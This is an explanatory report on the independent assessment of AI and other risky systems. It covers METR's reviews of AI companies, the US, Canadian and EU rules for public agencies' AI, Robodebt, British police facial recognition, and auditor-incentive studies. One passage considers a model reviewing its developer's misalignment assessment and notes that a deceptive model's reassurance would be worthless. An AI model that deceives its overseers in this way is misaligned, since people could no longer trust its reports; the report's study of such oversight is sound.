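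Cotra doubts that evaluators should mainly "verify" what companies claim. The companies' statements about losing control of AI are often too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate those questions themselves and produce new evidence. The record so far gives this view some support. METR appears to have gained more new information from studying transcripts and testing monitoring systems than from checking whether Anthropic's arguments were coherent.

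### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI backed giving evaluators employee-like access. That month, Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments.

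In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It says evaluators need independence and expertise in testing frontier models. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

This is a large change from the October review, for which METR had only the Risk Report. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to that review before the announcement and expect different terms in future. But access to evidence doesn't guarantee permission to publish it. METR calls its November study a high-access assessment, yet readers still could not see most of the best evidence. An outside evaluator who wants to warn the public may therefore have to leave out the reason for the warning, a problem employees don't have when they raise a concern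 with colleagues who have read the same documents.

### How much assurance does a review give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take much on trust. At higher levels, they see more of the organization and depend less on what it tells them. The highest level calls for continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

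Suppose Alder says it made ten attempts at each of its 50 hacking tasks. An auditor with little access might read Alder's summary and ask the safety team about it. One with more access could count the attempts in the original logs. An auditor who had to allow for deception would also need to know that Alder had not deleted any logs or run a secret set of tests.

METR's October 2026 review covered a single document, so it would offer little protection if a company left out something important. The November study had much broader access and probably belongs higher on the scale. Neither was designed to catch a company determined to deceive its reviewers. The missed transcripts also show that a company can give a reviewer incomplete records unintentionally, because Anthropic did not know which of its tests had been connected to the internet.

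### A company's own model as the reviewer

Anthropic also used Claude to review its misalignment assessment, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on that review. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review Anthropic's assessment.

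A model can compare a draft with far more documents than a person could read in the same time, and the company can rerun it after every edit. Such a review could well have caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no." Security is also simpler because the documents never leave the company.

The model's review is still a first-party assessment, since Anthropic trains the model, writes its instructions and chooses which files it can open. The report under review also concerned the risk that Mythos 5 itself was misaligned. If the model were deceptive, which is the case that matters most, its reassurance would be worthless. The review is more useful for finding specific errors, which a person can check against the original documents, than for confirming that the overall risk is low. Using another company's model would avoid part of the conflict of interest, but Anthropic would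 have to trust a competitor's system with its secrets.

### One evaluator and a few volunteers

METR wrote all five reviews in the table and took part in the Hugging Face investigation and both monitoring exercises. Its staff list now includes Greenblatt, who represented Redwood in that investigation. Any blind spot at METR would therefore affect most of the public record. AISI's work on Mythos 5 is a partial exception, and Anthropic's agreements with SecureBio and Accenture may lead to others.

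The companies also took part by choice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the Frontier Risk Report, while xAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not. Companies that invite reviewers may be more careful than the rest, or may expect to look good. They can also shape the findings by choosing which sections or dates reviewers can examine. Five reviews of Anthropic therefore give little indication of what METR would find at a company that had never let it do a review.

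There is also no comparison group to show what insiders would have caught on their own. METR's objections preceded many of the corrections to the 2025 sabotage report, but Anthropic's internal reviewers were reading the drafts too and might have caught some of the same problems. A company could test this fairly cheaply by choosing half the sections of a long risk report at random for outside review before publication. A separate panel would later count the errors in every section without knowing which ones the outsiders had seen. With a few dozen sections from several reports, the panel could start to estimate how many errors outside reviewers remove, though not how often their work prevents harm.

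## What happens when a public agency judges the AI it uses?

Tight budgets, ministers and a backlog of claims can push a public agency to launch an AI system, much as competition pushes a company. But unlike a company's customers, the people affected by an agency's mistakes usually can't go elsewhere. Someone who loses housing benefit has only one benefits agency to apply to, and people can't choose which police database holds their photograph.

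An agency's errors can look like success. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example runs its fraud tool on 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The tool flags 1,600 of the fraudulent claims (80 percent) and 4,900 of the honest ones (5 percent). If the agency stops every flagged payment, and each is worth $5,000 a year, it will report savings of $32.5 million. But $24.5 million of that comes from honest people. Some will appeal and win, while others will give up, and the agency will keep their money.

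Agencies also have reasons to be cautious, since courts can overturn their decisions and legislators can question their leaders in public. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a risk-averse culture in US agencies, where even skilled technologists may stick to conventional methods if they doubt their superiors will support an experiment. The conflict of interest is therefore probably most dangerous when leaders already want what a tool is supposed to deliver.

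### Who signs off

In the United States, the main rules for civilian agencies are in the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from these safeguards.

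Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs, expected savings, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system then comments on the assessment. Another official reads the comments and signs to accept the risk.

The reviewer has no veto. The memorandum also encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a program's results accept its risks. Those officials know the program well, but they benefit if the tool clears their backlog.

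Each agency's chief AI officer has a similar conflict. The officer promotes the agency's AI goals and also oversees compliance with the safeguards. After a written risk assessment, the officer can waive a safeguard if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must tell the budget office within 30 days but doesn't need its approval. The officer must also recertify the waiver every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary.

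Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, bases the level of scrutiny on a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, that the department using the system fills in itself. The questionnaire sorts systems into four levels by their likely effect on people, and the department must publish the results. For systems at level II or above, the department must get a peer review and publish at least a summary of it. The department picks the reviewer, who may be an academic, a contractor or an expert from another public body. The head of the department approves level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves level IV systems.

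The department's answers can therefore determine who has to approve its system. A raw score of 55 percent puts a system in level III. But if the department reports enough safeguards, the questionnaire takes 15 percent off the score, and the system drops to level II. The deduction is reasonable because good safeguards reduce risk, but the department that wants the system also describes the safeguards.

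The European Union's AI Act has a stronger outside check for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. A developer that has fully applied the EU's technical standards can assess such a system itself. Otherwise, an accredited outside body, often a private company, must assess it. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes that body's place. This public regulator generally has the independence of a data protection authority. The EU has postponed the start of these rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

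| Rules | Who makes the assessment | Who reviews it | Who can let the system go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency | A colleague who did not help develop the system | An agency official, who accepts the risk |
| Canada's directive | The department | From level II, an expert whom the department picks | The head of the department at level III; the Treasury Board at level IV |
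| EU AI Act, biometric systems for police and migration bodies | The developer | A market surveillance authority, unless the developer qualifies for self-assessment and chooses it | The police or migration body, once the system has passed |

### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave US agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. The rule is strong on paper, because an agency that doesn't add the safeguards has to switch its system off.

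Many agencies missed the deadline or left their records incomplete. They reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025. In mid-April, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A private register, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, used the budget office's data to count how many of the 445 had each safeguard. Agencies reported a finished independent review for 37 and an established appeal process for 16. For 318, they gave no answer in the review field.

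An agency may have done the review even if it left the field blank, and many of the 445 systems were not yet in use. The file may also leave out later updates. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses around the deadline.

The figures still look much worse than those from before the rules changed. According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, by December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the uses that could affect people's rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. But agencies supplied the figures themselves both times, and the definition of a risky use changed in between, so the comparison can't show how much actual checking stopped.

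FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded to the deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

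Other agencies reclassified their tools. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools were not high-impact after all, which exempted them from the safeguards. That may well be right for a general office assistant. Energy was also one of the few agencies to use a waiver, which removed the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Brookings found 32 systems that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. However, 85 percent of the risky systems that Brookings could match across the two years kept a high-impact label.

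### Homeland Security

The high-impact label matters most at the Department of Homeland Security, whose AI tools can help decide whom officers stop, detain or deport. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact. The department had decided another 46 were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories that the rules presume are.

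One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it may deport. The department said the tool only produced address data and was not a principal basis for decisions. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the department avoids the high-risk label by pointing out that a person reviews the output. Froude works at Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the administration, but M-25-21 gives the argument some support because it allows agencies to label a system high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

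Human review also takes staff. Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) that an Agriculture Department technology official said budget cuts had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable." An agency that relies on human review to justify lighter rules should at least show that its reviewers have time to disagree with the software.

Even a high-impact label didn't ensure that an agency finished its checks before using an AI. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches people's faces and fingerprints to government records, in May 2025. Eight months later, it still had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

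Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* says the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool without explanation and deleted its earlier answers about risk. ICE had moved a license plate reader back to "pilot," although it had been in operation since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them.

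ICE had also retired its "Hurricane Score," which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending. The inventory did not explain why, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the safety rules influenced the decision.

A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on particular uses, as Wilkinson reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that requirements the department can waive this way are not rules. He said a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

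### Robodebt and the missing legal advice

Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, which is a more basic problem than missing paperwork. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. From 2015, the welfare agency took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every two weeks.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job. The calculation spread their income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 for every two weeks, including the 13 periods when they earned nothing and were entitled to benefits. The agency then claimed it had overpaid them, and they had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

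Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages did not fit the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the proposal to cabinet still said no new law was needed. The government expected the scheme to save well over A$1 billion. The commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2018, an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft and continued the scheme.

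Independent bodies reviewed the scheme while it was running. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but its report did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled against the method in several cases. The agency did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court, whose public ruling could have affected every debt.

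The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The Ombudsman was independent but relied on the departments for evidence, and the tribunal could cancel individual debts but could not end the scheme.

### British police and the cost of fewer leads

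British police forces run around 25,000 searches a month to compare images of unknown people with about 19 million custody photographs, according to *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the search software. NPL (2025) followed international standards for biometric testing, and the police at first acted on the result.

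The laboratory found large differences between groups. At one of the lower settings, the false positive rates were 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database. At those rates, in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, the software would still suggest somebody about 55 times if the people were Black and less than once if they were white.

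Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs ordered a stricter setting that required two faces to look more alike before the software reported a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and police forces complained. The chiefs reversed the change the next month.

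At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have cut the number of searches with leads from 14,000 to 3,500. The complaint deserves some weight, because a stricter setting can also lose correct matches and leave a violent criminal free. But counting leads gives a wrong match the same value as a right one. To weigh the trade-off, the chiefs needed to know how many of the 10,500 lost leads pointed to the right person.

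The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator check every match, and that no decision rests on the software alone. In November 2026, however, the police inspectorate found that these checks were unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and others did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that count would exclude any that the forces had not recognized as mistakes.

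The data protection regulator, the ICO, could have challenged the police sooner if it had known about the bias in their facial recognition technology. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney says it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this." The ICO learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

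The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. It also asked for the inspection that found the weak checks. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces plans for an independent watchdog. The laboratory had reported the bias even though the Home Office was paying for the test, but the police chiefs still controlled the setting.

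### Amsterdam gives up its model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint investigation in June 2025. The city wanted a fair alternative to the secretive systems that had caused scandals elsewhere in the Netherlands. It consulted outside experts and a council that represented benefit recipients, and the council objected to the whole idea.

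The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reduced this gap by giving some training examples more weight than others. The city then ran a three-month pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding those who needed it.

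Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of welfare, had supported the project but ended it after the pilot. By then the city had spent several hundred thousand euros. The corrected model would probably have looked ready for use if the city had tested it only on old cases.

### What public auditors found

Unlike METR at the AI companies, public auditors can often examine an agency without an invitation. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. One of the six was a police system for predicting where crime would happen, which the police had not checked for bias. In 2024, the court counted 433 AI systems in the central government and found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half.

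In the United States, inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit, but the law protects their independence. In January 2026, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had approved AI chat tools for use with patient information without a formal system for tracking risks to patients. This gap is serious because a chatbot that leaves an important fact out of a medical summary could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. Three months later, the department reported that it complied with M-25-21. Both statements could be true, because an agency can complete a form for each tool and still have no reliable way to learn about injuries.

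An inspector general's audit found shortcomings in how the Department of Homeland Security oversaw its AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The department's public inventory had also been incomplete. Lawfare reports that it showed only 23 AI tools in May 2024, when ICE ran about 42.

An audit with a narrow scope can produce a much more reassuring result. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the inventory contains little information about how well the immigration tools work. An agency can meet a reporting requirement by stating that an assessment is still in progress.

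Auditors can also find faults in the rules themselves. The same office compared the budget office's guidance with ten privacy problems that experts had identified, and HSToday's *GAO* reports that the guidance did not fully address eight of them. None of these auditors can order an agency to switch a system off, but legislators and courts can act on their reports.

Governments can weaken their auditors too. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one for Veterans Affairs. In May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from about 94 to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and its work includes systems that use AI. It reports to Congress as well as to the secretary.

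Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The military services do run their own tests, so some overlap is plausible. But the services also want the weapons, and the office exists to check their conclusions. If the workload stays the same, a staff half the size will have to examine fewer systems or spend less time on each. The office is still legally independent, but that is of limited use if it has too few people to look for problems.

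### Why some agencies stopped

Agencies do stop using AI systems, and they listed roughly 9 percent of about 3,600 uses as retired in the 2025 US inventory, according to FedScoop. They may have retired many of these because a contract ended or a better tool came along. In 2025, police in New South Wales, Australia, stopped using an algorithm from the supplier of Britain's system but gave no official reason, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Few cases have a known reason, and journalists or public inquiries chose most of those, so any pattern is tentative.

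Timing seems to have mattered a lot. Amsterdam tested Smart Check while caseworkers could still do the job without it, so the city could stop and lose little more than the money already spent. Australia had counted on Robodebt's savings before the scheme began, and British police had been using their search tool for about a decade. In both places, stopping meant giving up something officials already relied on.

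The choice of comparison may also have mattered. Amsterdam tested whether its model was better than its caseworkers, with disappointing results. British police forces compared the number of leads they got under the stricter setting with the number they were used to. Because the bias had produced some of the earlier leads, correcting it was bound to look like a loss.

Separating assessors from users does not explain why Amsterdam stopped and the others did not. Smart Check's developers worked for the city, and the official who ended the project had supported it. Robodebt continued despite an independent ombudsman and a tribunal, and British police returned to the biased setting despite a test by a separate laboratory. Amsterdam is a single case, and another official might have kept the model. Still, it suggests that an agency can make an honest decision about its own system if the evidence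 arrives early and stopping is easy.

When an agency would find it expensive to stop using a system, someone outside the agency may have to force it to stop. The government ended Robodebt only when it faced defeat in a court that could rule on the scheme's legal basis. The American deadline was meant to get the same result without a lawsuit, and it led a few agencies to pause or retire tools. Agencies would have found the deadline harder to avoid if they had needed outside approval to downgrade a system or call it a pilot.

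## Does it matter who pays and picks the assessor?

An organization that wants an outside opinion on its AI usually chooses the assessor and often pays for the work. The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. When factories could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors, the auditors falsely passed far fewer of them, and the dirtiest factories polluted less. But the researchers also had someone check the auditors' work, so the results can't be attributed to payment alone.

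### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each factory hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's wastewater and boiler fumes, and report to the factory and the regulator.

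The old system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

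To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors also reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit.

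The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year. That was enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
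- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False passes fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the new system.

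About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it by almost half. The researchers believe those readings were real, because the same factories had a record of violations.

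The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The way the regulator penalized factories probably explains why. The regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior mainly where owners expected a serious penalty.

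### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of choosing and paying auditors, because every factory in the new system got all four changes. Testing every combination of the changes would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, which are too small for reliable comparisons.

Paying auditors for accuracy may have improved their reports. Under the new system, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year as factories cleaned up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accurate readings. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the jump suggests that some auditors had still been underreporting pollution, even though the factories neither chose nor paid them.

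Duflo and colleagues also found what they call tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Near the end of the experiment, engineers began checking factories still under the old system as well. Auditors with a recently checked client reported more accurately at factories that still paid them.

They also argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could take the money without visiting the factory if nobody checked the readings. Checks alone would be less effective if factories could still reward an auditor known to be lenient by hiring it again. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

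Suppose a common fund pays for an outside test of Alder's hacking model, but Alder can choose among three evaluators. Two usually work hard enough to find that the model can solve 12 tasks, while the third usually stops after finding 6. Alder has an incentive to pick the third, which gives the other two an incentive to try less hard next year. Pooling the companies' money therefore helps much less if each company still picks its own evaluator.

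The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but consider these figures far from definitive. The evidence is still unusually strong because the experiment was randomized and measured the reform's effect on the harm itself.

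### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when bond issuers pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this problem, both weaker than their own experiment.

Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as one would expect if the hope of future fees softened its judgment. However, companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways, such as having more complicated finances that honest analysts disagree about more often.

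Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency that assessed collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, its source of income alone cannot explain the difference. The surveillance team may have used better methods, but it may also have felt less pressure to please clients. An AI evaluator that charges fees could similarly separate the staff who negotiate contracts from the staff who judge results.

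### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried client-paid audits for AI. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

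The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7, which is their rate divided by the men's. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

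For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result.

The results that employers published looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This is second-hand evidence from people who sell audits, but it would explain why the published results looked so good.

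Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense. According to *Null Compliance*, an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed all 116 audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months. Those audits covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

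Missing data was a serious problem in the audits. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also rejects 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 42 of 120 women, or 35 percent, and the true ratio is 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in this way. An honest auditor can report that data is missing but can't supply it. Auditors also typically can't see the tool's training data or inner workings, because the employer leases the tool from another company.

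The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department also relied on complaints from the public, but 75 percent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to make most of the comptroller's recommended changes, such as asking some employers to demonstrate their tools.

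New York has no comparison group, so nobody knows how employers would have behaved if the city had picked the auditors. Letting employers decide whether the law applied to them and control publication may well have done more damage than letting them control the fee. Even an auditor chosen at random would have nothing to audit at a company that said the law did not apply. Some employers say they have stopped using the tools in New York, possibly because of the law, but the available data aren't enough to tell whether discrimination has fallen.

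Control over publication was already a problem before the law took effect. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to the conflicting accounts of an audit that the consulting company ORCAA did for HireVue, which sells hiring software. A client that controls publication can mislead the public about even a careful audit.

### Who pays the evaluators of frontier AI?

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so an evaluator can grow quite large without charging AI companies.

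Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, takes the opposite approach and generally asks the organizations it works for to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants AI evaluation to become an established industry in which evaluators earn a fair fee. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it does not accept separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in an organization from working on that organization's evaluation.

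These rules remove the most obvious temptations, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still want the next contract. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers paid a fixed fee also favored their clients, even in valuations that the clients would never see.

Donations can create a different conflict. An evaluator that depends heavily on one donor might hesitate to publish findings that contradict the donor's views, whether the donor thinks AI is very dangerous or fairly safe. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. There is no sign that Epoch has held back findings for this reason, and because it lists every donation of $70,000 or more, outsiders can look for such influence. Having many donors, as METR does, should reduce the risk if no single donor gives most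 of the money.

### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR still needs access that only the companies can give, and they can withdraw it. METR's Elizabeth Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several laboratories also let METR use their models free for research unrelated to a specific evaluation, so METR has more to lose than the chance to do its next review. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies can shop around for lenient auditors and influence the results by deciding which auditors get privileged information.

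METR has been unusually frank about how this affected its early 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report. But METR let each company drop out silently until that company had approved the use of its private information, so the public might never have found out if a fifth company had joined and then left.

METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it was slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

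METR stands by its conclusions, and cutting a weak claim is often good editing. But readers can't tell whether METR would have cut an equally weak claim that made a company look good. The lack of comparisons is also a loss to customers and regulators, who may want to know which company has the worst safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who repeats the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
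| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers, for 20 percent of readings |
| New York hiring audits | The employer | The employer | A city department, which found one problem in 32 reviews |
| METR | The AI company, if METR agrees | Donors, though companies provide free use of their models | Nobody on a regular basis |
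| Apollo Research | The client, if Apollo agrees | Usually the client | Nobody on a regular basis |

METR's funding resembles the new system in Gujarat, but a laboratory can still refuse to work with METR, and no independent team routinely repeats METR's tests. The Gujarat results are therefore only limited evidence that donor funding alone makes an evaluator accurate.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some contributors to the paper work at METR and Apollo, which could benefit from more demand for audits. Still, the proposed contract terms address a problem that no evaluator can solve alone, since neither METR nor Apollo can force a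 laboratory to accept an evaluator it did not choose.

One drawback of random assignment is that a new evaluator needs time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments lasting longer than a year may work better in complex settings such as financial auditing, and the same is probably true of frontier AI. Whatever the length, the laboratory should not be able to end the assignment because it dislikes the findings.

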